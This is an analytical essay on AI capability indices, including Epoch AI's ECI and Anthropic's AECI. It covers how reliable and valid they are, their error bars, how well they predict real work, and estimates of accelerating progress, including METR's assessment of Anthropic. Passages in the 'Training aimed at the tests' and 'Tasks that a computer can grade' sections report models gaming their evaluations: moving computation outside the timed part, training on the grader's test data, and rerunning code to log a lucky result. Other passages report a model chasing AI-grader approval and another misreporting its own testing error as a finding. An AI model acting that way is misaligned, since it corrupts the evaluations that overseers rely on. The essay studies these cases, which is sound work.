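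The index maker should publish the headline and filtered series together, covering the same models and dates. In the worked example, readers can see from the gap between 6 and 3.3 that an unusual result is driving the headline figure. The filtered results range from 3 to 4, and publishing that range would show how much the filtered figure depends on the choice of filter. Tyler Atkinson of the Dallas Fed gave similar advice about inflation in May 2026, telling Reuters' Ann Saphir that policymakers "don't just look at a single measure".

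Finally, someone should review every excluded or trimmed benchmark separately and publish the finding. The reviewer should check whether changes in grading, software, settings or access to answers explain the change in score, then ask what new ability could explain any remainder. Tests of dangerous skills need this review even when their scores look ordinary, because a filter may have given them little or no weight. If the reviewer cannot explain a large gain before a release decision is due, the company should treat it as real and test the skill directly, because wrongly dismissing the gain could lead the company to put a dangerous model into general use.

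## Checking that the index measures what the decision needs

A measure is *reliable* if it gives nearly the same result when repeated with different data, such as another set of benchmarks. It is *valid* for a decision if it measures the quantity the decision depends on. An index can pass every check for noise and still not be valid. For example, a spelling test may rank job applicants the same way every time and still be a poor guide to who would make a good editor.

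Reliability is easier to check than validity, because an index maker can do it with scores it already has. Checking validity requires evidence from outside the index.

### How Anthropic tested the AECI

Anthropic checked its index in three ways. First, it refit the index 100 times on random 80% samples of the benchmarks, which produced the error bars in its charts.

Those bars are probably too short to show how far a score might move with a different, equally good set of benchmarks. The random samples overlap heavily, so the refits vary less than indices built from separate sets would. For a simple average of equally noisy benchmarks, the variance across 80% samples is (1 − 0.8) / 0.8, or a quarter, of the variance across fresh sets of the original size, which makes the spread half as wide. The AECI isn't a simple average, but doubling the length of the bars gives a rough estimate of how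 far a score might move.

Random sampling also misses faults that related benchmarks share. Suppose five coding benchmarks in a large index run on the same software, and a bug in it favours one model. A random 80% sample leaves out all five only about once in 3,000 refits, so the bug affects practically every result. For the second check, Anthropic removed whole families of benchmarks, and groups of models, then refitted the index. It reports that the slope ratio (how much faster the index has risen recently than before) was relatively stable, but gives no figures, so readers can't tell which family mattered most.

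The third check tests whether new models routinely look like leaps when they come out and like ordinary steps a year later. This could happen because the difficulty of new benchmarks is easy to overestimate at first. Anthropic refitted the whole index as of each past release date, using only the data available at the time (*walk-forward* analysis). If earlier models had also looked like breaks in the trend when they were new, the apparent break at Claude Mythos Preview would mean little. Anthropic describes this analysis but doesn't give its results.

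Refits cannot reveal a mistake that they all share. When Anthropic introduced the AECI, it mistakenly gave the anchor score of 130 to the October 2024 update of Claude 3.5 Sonnet instead of the June original, according to *Predicting Time Horizon from Anthropic's Internal ECI*, a post by a statistical consultant. Anthropic corrected this with its next model. The error did not affect rankings or the slope ratio, because it stretched or shifted every score in the same way. But a company that had promised extra safeguards at a fixed AECI value would have applied them at the wrong level of capability.

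Scores on the public ECI also change. *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* (Jaeho Lee) gives Claude Fable 5.1 an ECI of 164, two points behind GPT-6 Astra. *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) gives the same Claude model 166. That two-point difference is as large as the gap Lee reported between the two leading companies.

### Why error bars widen at the frontier

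Easy benchmarks widened Mythos Preview's error bar. We can calculate the size of this effect for the benchmark in the earlier worked example, which had a slope of 0.139. We assume that its scores typically miss the prediction by 10 percentage points when the expected score is 50%, and by less when it is near 0% or 100%, as in Epoch AI's method.

| Model's level compared with the benchmark's difficulty | Expected score | Typical error in the model's estimated ECI | Benchmarks needed to match one at the model's level |
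|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 50% | 2.9 points | 1 |
| 10 points above | 80% | 3.6 points | 1.6 |
| 20 points above | 94% | 6.1 points | 4.5 |
| 30 points above | 98% | 12 points | 17 |

Scores do become less noisy near 100%, but they also become much less sensitive to ability, and the second effect is stronger.

Now suppose an index has 20 such benchmarks, two at the newest model's level and 18 that are 30 points easier. The 18 easy benchmarks together provide about as much information on that model as one hard benchmark, so the model's score depends mostly on the two hard ones. A random 80% sample leaves out four benchmarks, and 37% of these samples leave out at least one of the two hard ones. The model's estimated score can therefore change a lot from one refit to the next, while the scores of older models hardly change.

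More refits would measure this uncertainty more precisely, but only harder benchmarks can reduce it, and Anthropic describes their supply as a bottleneck. Until they exist, a safety reviewer should pay most attention to the top of the error bar, because the model may be that capable.

### Whether one number is enough

The ECI and AECI both assume that a single ability explains scores on every benchmark. Epoch AI supports this assumption with rank correlations between benchmarks, where 1 means that two benchmarks rank models in exactly the same order. The median correlation across 17 benchmarks was 0.73. It was 0.79 for pairs in the same category and 0.68 for pairs in different categories, so a model's rank on one kind of test is a fairly good guide to its rank on another.

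Some of that agreement comes from comparing old models with new ones. Epoch AI's *benchmark scores are well correlated* points out that models released years apart differ on almost any task, which raises the correlation between benchmarks that cover a long period. A company choosing between two current models will probably find less agreement between benchmarks.

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* looks for further dimensions with principal component analysis. This method finds the weighted sum of benchmark scores that captures the most variation between models, then the sum that captures the most of what remains, and so on. The first sum captured about half the variation. It looks like general capability because its weights were all positive and fairly similar. Among the main contributors, they ranged from 0.30 for GPQA Diamond to 0.19 for the hardest FrontierMath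 problems.

The second sum was only slightly larger than random data would produce. It had positive weights on tests in which a model works as an agent, such as The Agent Company (0.42) and OSWorld (0.35), and negative weights on tests of vision and advanced maths. The five highest-ranked models were all Claude models and the five lowest were all from OpenAI, hence the name "Claudiness".

This analysis may understate the differences between models. Most cells in the table were empty, and Epoch AI filled them using the five nearest neighbours in the data, which would tend to make the scores look more alike than they are.

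The same pattern appeared in 2026. Lee gives GPT-6 Astra 170 for maths and 164 for software engineering, while Fable 5.1 scored 167 for software engineering. A company that chose a coding model by overall ECI would have picked Astra, although Fable 5.1 was three points better at coding. On a coding benchmark with a slope of 0.139, Fable 5.1 should score about 60% where Astra scores 50%.

A single number works much less well for comparing models with people. Most people solve nearly all the puzzles in ARC-AGI but do little better than chance on the science questions in GPQA, and many models show the opposite pattern. No single ranking can fit both facts. A policy lab that added human test-takers to the ECI in 2026 therefore left eight benchmarks that people find easy out of its one-number version. It then built a second version with four abilities, in which each benchmark has a separate weight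 for each ability. These were its results in late August 2026:

| Ability | Typical benchmarks | Best AI models compared with people |
|---|---|---|
| Fluid intelligence | ARC-AGI, ARC-AGI-2 | Probably above the average person, below experts |
| Scientific knowledge and reasoning | GPQA, FrontierMath, chemistry and biology questions | Probably above every group, including committees of experts |
| Agentic capabilities | SWE-Bench Pro, Remote Labor Index | About level with skilled generalists |
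| Older question answering | OpenBookQA, BoolQ | Unknown, because no frontier model has taken the main tests |

The four-ability version predicted left-out scores better than the one-number version, by about 30 times the margin of error. But the scores alone did not determine what the four abilities were, and repeated runs found different sets. To get a stable answer, the lab had to assume that experts are at least as good as ordinary people at everything, and that newer models in a family usually improve. Even then, four of the ten runs placed the human groups differently, and in those runs the best models were still below the average person on fluid intelligence. The evidence is strong that comparisons with people need more than one dimension, but much weaker that these four are the right ones.

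In the science comparison behind the "above every group" result, every model since 2023 scored above the human baselines. This suggests that the tests measure recall of facts across a whole field more than the ability to do research. The result is of little use in deciding whether AI could replace a company's researchers.

### Predicting results outside the index

Lewis's objection that success on benchmarks may not reflect ability at other work applies regardless of the number of dimensions. One way to test this is to check whether the index predicts a result that wasn't used to build it, such as METR's time horizon before Epoch AI added it to the ECI. In Ho and colleagues' comparison, a few single benchmarks predicted time horizons better than the original index did, but each had at most 13 models in common with METR, so the difference may be due to chance.

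The consultant's post on the AECI made a more demanding test possible. Its author read the values from Anthropic's chart, fitted a straight line between the AECI and the logarithm of METR's time horizons, and got an R² above 0.99 for the 50% horizon. That is less impressive than it sounds, since two series that both rise steadily over a few Claude models will nearly always fit a line well. The author then used the line to predict horizons for two models before METR had published them:

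| Model | Task length at 50% success | Task length at 80% success |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 18.8 hours | 2.6 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 40.3 hours | 5.5 hours |

METR could not properly check the 40-hour figure, because its longest task took 30 hours and very few took more than 16. But METR's chart shows an 80% horizon of about 4 hours for Mythos Preview, according to *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, a November 2026 essay on Ramez Naam's website. The predicted 80% horizon was nearly 40% too long. A time horizon doubles with roughly every five ECI points, so the error was a little over two points, which is good for a forecast about a model that broke the earlier trend.

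This success shows that the AECI predicts another set of tests that computers can mostly grade. According to the essay, such predictions fail badly for work inside AI companies. Models succeeded 80% of the time on real internal tasks that would take a person about 9 minutes at Google, or 16 minutes at OpenAI. The OpenAI figure already includes an upward adjustment for ambiguous or impossible requests and faulty tools. Horizons calculated from the ECI were 41 and 33 times as long, respectively. A 33-fold gap is about five doublings, or 25 ECI points, more than the distance between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5.

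Part of the gap comes from how METR measured task length. It timed generally skilled programmers, but according to the essay, a specialist who already knows the project could be up to ten times faster. A full tenfold difference would still leave gaps of about fourfold at Google and threefold at OpenAI. Staff may also give AI the tasks they expect to be awkward and do the easy ones themselves, which would lower AI's success rate on tasks of a given length.

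The essay also reports that from June to October 2026, the length of task that models could handle at OpenAI grew much more slowly than forecasts from METR's chart implied. A fixed conversion factor can't explain that difference. Five months is a short period, but if the difference continues, the index will increasingly overstate progress on this kind of work, even though it could still rank models correctly.

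### Comparing the index with real work

Epoch AI tested models on its own staff's work. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes the first round, which included tasks such as designing graphics and planning research projects. Mantell and Stewart report a total of 11 tasks and six models. The researchers graded each result against a list of what they would require from a human employee, and a score of 100% meant that Epoch AI could safely hand the task over. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra both averaged 65%.

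A score of 65% does not mean AI can do 65% of the job. Epoch AI would have rejected each of these pieces of work or sent it back for revision. The models may also have met the easier requirements and missed the hard ones. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was testing too little room to answer, so 22% of runs produced no answer. It then presented those failures as an important finding about the models.

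*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, November 2026) reported on the next generation of models. The two models in the title led the ECI and were roughly tied, but on hand-graded tasks Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%. Someone choosing a research assistant by ECI would have missed this 17-point difference. Neither model met the employee standard on any task, although two Claude models reached a contractor's level at analysing a data centre.

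The sample is small, though. If the November average covered 11 equally weighted tasks, a 17-point gap could come from a moderate difference on every task or from complete success instead of complete failure on two. Epoch AI also removes tasks that models have mastered. It dropped a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 usually got it right on the first try, and it now partly automates that step. So the finding that no model met the standard applies only to the tasks that remain.

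Other tests of professional work put the two models in the opposite order. OpenAI reported that GPT-6.2 Astra was 5.5 percentage points ahead of Fable 5.2 on Agents' Last Exam, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026). The comparison was uneven because Astra was scored on all 122 tasks and Fable on 113. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) also ranked Astra first, on 206 tasks in 11 fields including chip design, law and finance, but called it bad at software engineering.

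These results don't contradict Hong's, because the jobs were different. A law firm should give more weight to the legal tests, and a research group to Epoch AI's. It would be even better for both to try the models on a sample of their own work.

Differences in grading may also matter. Mowshowitz, in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, writes that GPT-6.2 Astra is very good at "going after what an AI grader will regard highly", which may not be what the user wanted. This would help explain why the model did worse when Hong graded by hand, but Mowshowitz relies mainly on users' impressions. Hong also found that models preferred their own output to better human work. Replacing human graders with AI to save money could therefore hide the problem the test was meant to find.

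### Training aimed at the tests

Hong and colleagues compare training a model for particular benchmarks to preparing a school student for the SAT. Models can also raise a score without using the skill being tested. In a test of speeding up AI training, Mythos Preview moved the computation outside the part that the grader timed. In a forecasting test, it found the grader's test data and trained on it. Anthropic examined records of the runs, caught both cases, and excluded them from the final scores.

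Deliberately training a model for a skill isn't necessarily cheating. Epoch AI thinks Anthropic has made Claude good at agentic coding on purpose, and customers benefit. If developers keep collecting training data for more kinds of work, benchmark scores and usefulness may keep rising together.

It is unclear what the index implies about skills that nobody trained or tested. Epoch AI describes two possibilities. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on seemingly unrelated tasks, so a developer who improves it improves performance on all of them. In a "contingent" world, each skill needs separate work, and scores rise together only because developers work on all the skills at once. Both worlds would produce similar benchmark results. Epoch AI takes Claudiness as slight evidence for the contingent world, since Claude's strength at coding did not make it exceptional at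 advanced maths.

This matters most for a safety reviewer who wants to infer an untested danger from a general score. In a deep world, a high index would be a reason to expect skill in a dangerous field even without a test. In a contingent world, a model with a high index could have little dangerous skill, and one with a modest index could have a lot.

Epoch AI suggests testing models on a benchmark of an unusual task and checking whether the scores track general capability. But outsiders rarely know what a model was trained on, so they can't be sure which tasks are unusual for it. People also tend to notice benchmarks on which the best models do badly, which could make models' abilities look narrower than they are.

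A more limited check is practical now. If a model gains 12 points on a public coding benchmark but only 4 on a new private one of similar difficulty, about a third of the gain has carried over. The tester should also run an older model on both benchmarks, in case the private one is less sensitive to improvement.

### Tasks that a computer can grade

Most benchmarks use tasks with clear right answers because a computer can grade them easily. Hong and colleagues found that models did better on clearly defined work, such as coding and data analysis, than on tasks requiring judgement. An index built mostly from clearly defined tasks will therefore overstate how well models do on tasks requiring judgement.

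Anthropic concluded that Mythos Preview could not replace its researchers mainly from daily experience of using it, and admits that this judgement is hard to document because the model did so well on formal tests. In one case, after Mythos Preview had finished making a program faster, it ran about 160 more experiments, many of which repeated identical code to try to get a lucky measurement, and it recorded one such outlier as a new best. A grader that scored only the best time would have rewarded this.

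Automatic grading lets testers run thousands of attempts and apply the same rule to every model, while human graders are slow and may disagree. For some decisions the bias hardly matters. For example, a cyberattack on a test system either works or fails, so a computer can often judge it well. But an automatically graded test can still be flawed. In October 2026, Epoch AI rated one benchmark as verified and three as flawed, and lacked enough information to judge four others.

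Human grading can also work on a larger scale than in Epoch AI's study. The Remote Labor Index uses real freelance projects in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis. Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* explains that human evaluators compare each result with a paid professional's. The headline figure is the share of projects on which the AI's work is at least as good. An index maker can include such benchmarks, but they will have little influence if the index also includes dozens of automatically graded ones.

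### A checklist for a particular decision

Some of the limits below are matters of judgement, so whoever uses the index should settle them in advance.

| Test | Pass condition |
|---|---|
| Random removal of benchmarks | The decision stays the same across the 95% range from the refits, even after doubling its width |
| Removal of benchmark families | The decision stays the same whichever single family the analyst removes |
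| Refitting at past release dates | Earlier models did not show similar jumps at release that later data erased |
| Benchmarks at the model's level | The model scores between 10% and 90% on at least four relevant benchmarks, and no single one of them decides the result |
| One dimension | The model's scores in the field that matters are close to what its overall index predicts; otherwise, use a separate score for that field |
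| Prediction of outside results | Forecasts made in advance, for models the analyst did not use in the fit, miss by less than the difference that would change the decision |
| Real work | On a sample of the user's own tasks, people who don't know which model did the work rank the models as the index does |
| Training aimed at the tests | Gains on new private tests of the skill are about as large as gains on public ones, after allowing for how sensitive each test is |
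| Automatic grading | The conclusion also holds on tasks that people grade, unless a computer can fully check success at the real task |

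## Estimating the pace of progress from an index

An index score measures one model's capability, so estimating the pace of progress requires scores from at least two models and the time between their releases. For example, Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 10.5 points higher on the AECI than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic had released eight months earlier. This is a rate of about 15 points a year.

Two scores make a shaky estimate, because an error in either one goes straight into the result. Analysts who want to know whether progress has sped up usually include more models and follow four steps:

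1. Keep only the capability frontier, meaning the models that each scored higher than every earlier one. Small, cheap models would otherwise drag the line down.
2. Choose a *breakpoint*, a date on which the pace may have changed.
3. Fit one straight line to the frontier models before the breakpoint and another to those after it, usually by least squares, which minimises the squared gaps between the line and the scores. The slope of each line is a number of points per year.
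4. Divide the later slope by the earlier one to get the *slope ratio*.

A slope ratio of 1 means the pace did not change, and a ratio of 2 means it doubled. Stretching the whole scale evenly leaves the ratio unchanged, so ratios from the ECI and the AECI are easier to compare than slopes. However, stretching only the top of the scale would change the ratio.

### How dates and models change the ratio

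Epoch AI found that the best score on the public ECI rose 1.9 times as fast after April 2024 as in the two years before. The same comparison can be made for other dates using Epoch's table of scores, which runs to December 2025. The figures below come from least-squares lines fitted to the scores of the record-setting models in that table, with the model at the breakpoint counted in both lines.

| Start of the earlier line | Breakpoint | Points a year before | Points a year after | Slope ratio |
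|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2021 (Gopher) | April 2024 (GPT-4 Turbo) | 8.2 | 15.9 | 1.9 |
| December 2021 (Gopher) | September 2024 (o1-mini) | 8.7 | 13.5 | 1.6 |
| March 2022 (GPT-3.5) | April 2024 (GPT-4 Turbo) | 3.8 | 15.9 | 4.1 |
| March 2023 (GPT-4) | April 2024 (GPT-4 Turbo) | 1.1 | 15.9 | 14 |

The ratio of 14 is arithmetically correct but absurd as a description of AI progress. A line that starts at GPT-4 covers only three models and little besides the following year, when the best score barely moved. The later slope is identical in three of the four rows, so most of the disagreement is about how fast progress was earlier.

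Slopes fitted over short periods are also sensitive to errors in individual scores. If five frontier models come out at equal intervals over a year and the last one's score is 2 points too high, the fitted slope is too high by 1.6 points a year. With only two models, released two months apart, the same error adds 12 points a year. If the earlier slope was 15 points a year, this raises the ratio of the later slope to the earlier one by 0.8.

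An analyst also has to date every model the same way. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview 61 days after it released Claude Opus 4.6, but its staff had an early version after 19 days. The AECI rose by about 8 points between the two models, a rate of 48 points a year using the announcement date or 154 using the internal date. Dating the older model by public release and the newer one by first internal use would make almost any company's progress appear to accelerate.

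The estimated pace also depends on the choice of tests. METR (2026) updated its time-horizon test in January and found that the trend was "somewhat sensitive to task composition". The original tasks had shown the time horizon doubling about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. METR could not compare the pace on the two versions over that whole period because it had not retested the models from before 2023.

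### Epoch AI's test for acceleration

Dividing one slope by another assumes that the pace changed once and was otherwise constant. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) compared eight kinds of curve, including several whose slope rises continuously. In the formulas, t is the number of years since the first model in the data, and the other letters are parameters estimated from the data.

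| Curve | Formula | What happens to the pace |
|---|---|---|
| Global linear | a + bt | It stays constant |
| Reasoning split | One line for reasoning models, another for the rest | It can change once, along with a jump in level |
| Piecewise linear | One line, or two lines with a breakpoint | It stays constant or changes once |
| Log-augmented linear | a + t(b + c ln t) | It rises, but more and more slowly |
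| Quadratic | a + bt + ct² | It rises by the same amount each year |
| Power law | a + b(t + t₀)^p, with p above 1 | It rises, and faster for a larger p |
| Exponential | a + be^(ct) | It rises by the same percentage each year |
| Hyperbolic | a + b/(t₀ − t) | It becomes infinite at a finite date |

The researchers fitted these curves to four measures. The first was the ECI, with a score for GPT-3.5 added to extend the series back to March 2022. The second was the logarithm of METR's time horizon at 50% success, where a straight line already means exponential growth in hours. The third was an index they built with a form of IRT from individual questions in several maths benchmarks, including FrontierMath and OTIS Mock AIME. The fourth was a similar index made from WeirdML V2, in which models write machine-learning code.

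A flexible curve can fit past scores closely and still forecast poorly, so Epoch AI judged the curves by their forecasts, using an *expanding-window* test. The analyst fits a curve to only the early models' scores, forecasts the later scores, and records the errors. The analyst then adds the next model to the early group and repeats.

Suppose an index is 100, 105, 110, 117 and 126 at half-year intervals. A straight line through the first three scores predicts 115 for the fourth, 2 points too low. A new line fitted to the first four predicts 122 for the fifth, 4 points too low. Growing shortfalls like these are a sign of acceleration, and a curve that bends upwards would have made smaller errors.

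The first ECI forecast used data up to June 2024. For the other measures, the first cutoff ranged from January 2024 for METR's time horizon to January 2025 for WeirdML V2. Epoch AI scored each curve by its typical error on models released within six months of the last data point, a period it had chosen in advance. It also recorded the errors for the next model alone and for periods of three, nine and twelve months.

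The researchers repeated each analysis with four versions of the data. One included only record-setting models, and another included the main numbered releases from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, whether or not they set records. The other two used a value for every day, either holding the record flat until a new model beat it or drawing a straight line from one record to the next. Without daily values, a company that starts to release models more often could seem to progress faster.

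Epoch AI tested how firmly one curve had outperformed the others by dropping one model at a time, or a tenth of the days at a time, and checking whether the best curve changed. Any curve that outperformed the overall best one in at least 5% of these trials joined a set of best performers. The method is rough, as Epoch AI acknowledges, and does not produce formal confidence intervals.

Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration compared with a single straight line from 2023 onwards. Across those three, the reasoning split fit best. Reasoning models, which work through a problem in text before answering, started with a one-off jump and then improved about two to three times as fast as other models. Several continuously accelerating curves fit nearly as well on individual measures, so the study could not determine a precise growth rate. The choice of curve greatly affects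 forecasts, because the reasoning split implies a steady pace from now on, while the hyperbolic curve implies explosive growth.

The reasoning split also relied partly on hindsight. By April 2026 people knew that reasoning models had changed the field, but a forecaster in early 2024 would not have known to separate the two groups. Reasoning is not necessarily the cause of the difference between them. Developers began using more reinforcement learning and more computing power per answer in the same few months, and Epoch AI cannot separate the effects of these changes.

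WeirdML V2 showed no acceleration, and a single straight line fitted the data best. Models get only five attempts to submit working code on this test and cannot use outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that recent reinforcement learning has not focused on such restricted conditions. But the data include only about one year of models from before the reasoning era, so the analysis could easily have missed an acceleration.

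The three accelerating measures cover mostly programming and maths, where a computer can check answers and developers have trained hardest. They are good evidence that progress on those tasks sped up around 2024, but much weaker evidence of a speed-up on tasks that are hard to grade. The fourth measure did not accelerate, which is another reason not to assume that the speed-up was general.

### A jump or a steeper slope

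The same question came up again with Mythos Preview in April 2026, this time about Claude models alone. Anthropic published slope ratios for more than one breakpoint. The AECI's slope rose from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year (a ratio of 1.86) with the break at Claude Opus 4.5, and from 15.7 to 67.4 (about 4.3) with the break at Opus 4.6.

These two ratios describe nearly the same improvement. Opus 4.5 came out about four and a half months before Mythos Preview, and Opus 4.6 two months before. Four and a half months at 28.8 points a year and two months at 67.4 both give a rise of about 11 points. Moving the breakpoint closer to the unusual model makes the same rise look more than twice as steep. The later breakpoint also leaves little besides Mythos Preview to determine the new slope, so 1.86 is the safer figure. Todd described the change as about six months of progress in two.

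Anthropic's next model, Claude Opus 4.7, did little to help estimate the pace of progress. The company had drawn a line through its eight frontier models up to Opus 4.6, and the line rose by 13.6 points a year on a corrected version of the index. Opus 4.7 scored about 1.0 point above that line, within the normal range of error, while Mythos Preview scored 5.8 points above it. This result does not support some readers' conclusion that progress had returned to normal, because Opus 4.7 scored lower than Mythos Preview, so it was not a frontier model and did not enter the slope ratio.

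At 13.6 points a year, 5.8 points equal about five months of progress. The forecast depends on whether Anthropic gained those five months once or had started to progress faster. If it was a one-off jump, later models will improve at the old rate and stay 5.8 points above the old trend line. If the slope is now 1.9 times as steep, the index will gain 12.2 more points a year than the old trend, or about one more a month.

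| Time since the change | Lead over the old trend after a one-off jump | Lead over the old trend with a slope ratio of 1.9 |
|---|---|---|
| At once | 5.8 points | 0 points |
| 6 months | 5.8 points | 6.1 points |
| 1 year | 5.8 points | 12.2 points |
| 2 years | 5.8 points | 24.5 points |

The two explanations, a jump and a steeper slope, predict almost the same score after six months. After two years their predictions differ by nearly 19 points, about the gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 on the public index. A company that plans its safeguards around a jump will expect the usual amount of time before the next model of similar importance, but it will have only about half that if the slope has changed.

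A single model above the line is consistent with both explanations. Anthropic judged in April that Mythos Preview's gains came from factors other than AI-accelerated research. This made a one-off jump the natural interpretation, but only results from later models could test it.

### What later Claude models showed

Anthropic published its system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on June 9, 2026. Fable 5.2 was available by mid-November and scored 9.5 points above Fable 5 on the version of the AECI that Kaplan used in December. The released Fable models improved at a rate of roughly 22 points a year. Changes to the index make an exact comparison with the spring figures unwise, but this rate is well above the old pace of 14 to 16 points a year. If Mythos Preview had been only a one-time jump, later models should have improved at about the old pace.

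In the system card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic reported that the AECI score was on the trend that had held since Mythos Preview. This helps show whether the new model was an outlier, but it is not reassuring about the pace of progress. If the slope had doubled in the spring, a model exactly on the new trend line would continue the doubled rate of progress. Readers need to know which earlier period a company is using for comparison when it calls a model "on trend".

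The autumn cards again gave the speed-up as a multiple. Mowshowitz reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the card for Claude Opus 5.5 put it at 1.5 times or more. That figure may describe research as a whole instead of the slope of the AECI, so it does not belong on the same chart as the others. The card for Claude Haiku 5.5 gave a speed-up of about 1.7 times.

In November, in the card for Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic reported a ratio of 1.88 (95% interval 1.62 to 2.28) and interpreted it as a change of slope rather than the one-off jump it had suggested earlier. The ratio was almost the same as April's 1.86, but the evidence for it was much stronger. In April, a single model could have produced it by luck or through an unusual training run, but by November several generations had continued along the steeper line.

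### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR, which had access to models that Anthropic had not released, reached almost the same number. It examined the company's data from August 12 to October 29, 2026, and published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) on November 5. In the main analysis, which Mowshowitz quotes, AECI scores had grown since October 2025 at 1.9 times their earlier rate (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8), so Anthropic had made roughly as much progress in one year as it would have made in two at the earlier rate.

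These are the estimates of Anthropic's pace in order:

| Where it appeared in 2026 | What it compares | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview card, April | AECI slopes before and after Opus 4.5 | 1.86 |
| Mythos Preview card, April | AECI slopes before and after Opus 4.6 | about 4.3 |
| Opus 4.7 card | Distance above the old line of 13.6 points a year | 1.0 point, against 5.8 for Mythos Preview |
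| Fable 5.1 card | Position relative to the trend since Mythos Preview | On trend |
| Opus 5.5 card, September | Speed-up, perhaps not an AECI slope ratio | at least 1.5 |
| Haiku 5.5 card | AECI pace, without METR's additional unreleased models | about 1.7 |
| METR's assessment, November | AECI slopes before and after October 2025, including unreleased models | 1.9 (1.5–2.8) |
| Mythos 5.2 card, November | AECI slopes | 1.88 (1.62–2.28) |

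METR and Anthropic both used Anthropic's scores, so the agreement between 1.9 and 1.88 is not independent confirmation. METR did choose its own methods, add evidence from inside the company and examine how easily the answer could change.

METR saw benchmark scores for internal models, data on training methods and computing power, and staff surveys, and it conducted about 15 interviews. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR did not test the unreleased models itself and had not asked to. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three recent unreleased models under the names METR was given: Model 2, which Anthropic finished training in July, Model 3 (August and September), and Model 4 (September and October).

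Adding recent unreleased models raised the estimate from the Haiku card's 1.7 to 1.9, as Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains. These models also made a lasting change in slope more plausible than a single jump. Mowshowitz thinks someone looking only at public models could still have argued for a jump at Mythos Preview followed by a return to the old pace, but that the internal models rule this out. METR placed a model that never went on sale on the same timeline by using the date when most employees could use it.

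dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, a LessWrong user's post, offers a less tidy reading. dprkay redrew METR's chart with only public models, then with only Opus models, and found that a jump at Mythos Preview followed by a slope 1.63 times the old one also matched the data well. METR's evidence counts against a jump alone, but not against a jump and an acceleration together.

The two readings are hard to tell apart so far. If the old trend was 13.6 points a year, a slope 1.9 times as steep from October 2025 would put Anthropic 12.2 points above that trend by October 2026. A jump of 5.8 points in April 2026, followed by a slope 1.63 times as steep as the old one, would put it 10.1 points above. The 2-point difference is smaller than the error on many single scores. By October 2027, Anthropic would be 24.5 points above the old trend on the first reading and 18.7 on the second, so models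 released over the next year should help show which reading fits better.

Two of the points METR added may contain less new information than they seem to. dprkay notes that Model 2 and an early version of Model 3 have the same dates as public models, and infers that each shares its pretraining with its public counterpart. The scores in each pair differ by 1.6 or 1.7 points, which is about three weeks of progress at the recent pace of about 29 points a year. If the inference is right, an analyst should not treat each pair as two independent signs of a steeper slope.

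The interval from 1.5 to 2.8 also leaves out some of the uncertainty. Brinsa explains that it covers errors in each model's score but not the choice of models. When METR tried other assumptions about how the difficulty of benchmark tasks is distributed, the estimate ranged from 1.1, which would mean almost no acceleration, to 2.9. Most of these assumptions fitted the data about equally well. Lewis objects that the scores alone cannot determine the distances between models, and this range shows how much that can affect the estimate.

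The earlier period could be misleading too. Anthropic progressed fairly slowly before late 2025, so the later pace may look exceptional partly because of what it followed, much as a line from GPT-4 to GPT-4 Turbo exaggerates the change in 2024. The AECI also mostly covers tasks that a computer can grade. The length of real tasks that AI could handle at OpenAI grew slowly, which is a reason not to extend the result to all work, but Anthropic has not published comparable data, according to *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*.

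Taking all this into account, most of the METR team thought that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate from March 2024 to October 2025. They would not have been surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3. This range is better for planning than the narrower statistical interval, because it includes doubts that the interval omits. METR also judged that AI's help with research probably caused most of the current acceleration, though not necessarily the part in late 2025.

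Outsiders cannot check much of the reasoning. METR controlled its conclusions, but Anthropic could redact any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. In a post that appears in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions. He wrote that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster, and accepted that removing them made METR's work harder to check. That is a plausible reason for secrecy, but it leaves the public with an index whose benchmarks are largely private, unreleased models it cannot test, and a judgement it has to take on trust.

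METR's access brought out a useful disagreement about wording. Anthropic's public risk report in August said that AI had sped up the company's research considerably but had not yet doubled the pace. In the private version, Anthropic's central estimate was just below 2, and it considered a figure above 2 plausible. Brinsa reports that METR calculated from the private data that one leading indicator implied 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) adds that the models of mid-July might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. When an estimate is this uncertain and this close to a round number, a company that publishes only whether it falls above or below that number hides most of what it knows.

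### Claude's trend or the industry's

All the AECI ratios compare Claude models with earlier Claude models. This can give a different answer from comparing them with all developers' models, as had already become clear in the argument over Mythos Preview. After METR's assessment came out, nostalgebraist argued this point further in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*.

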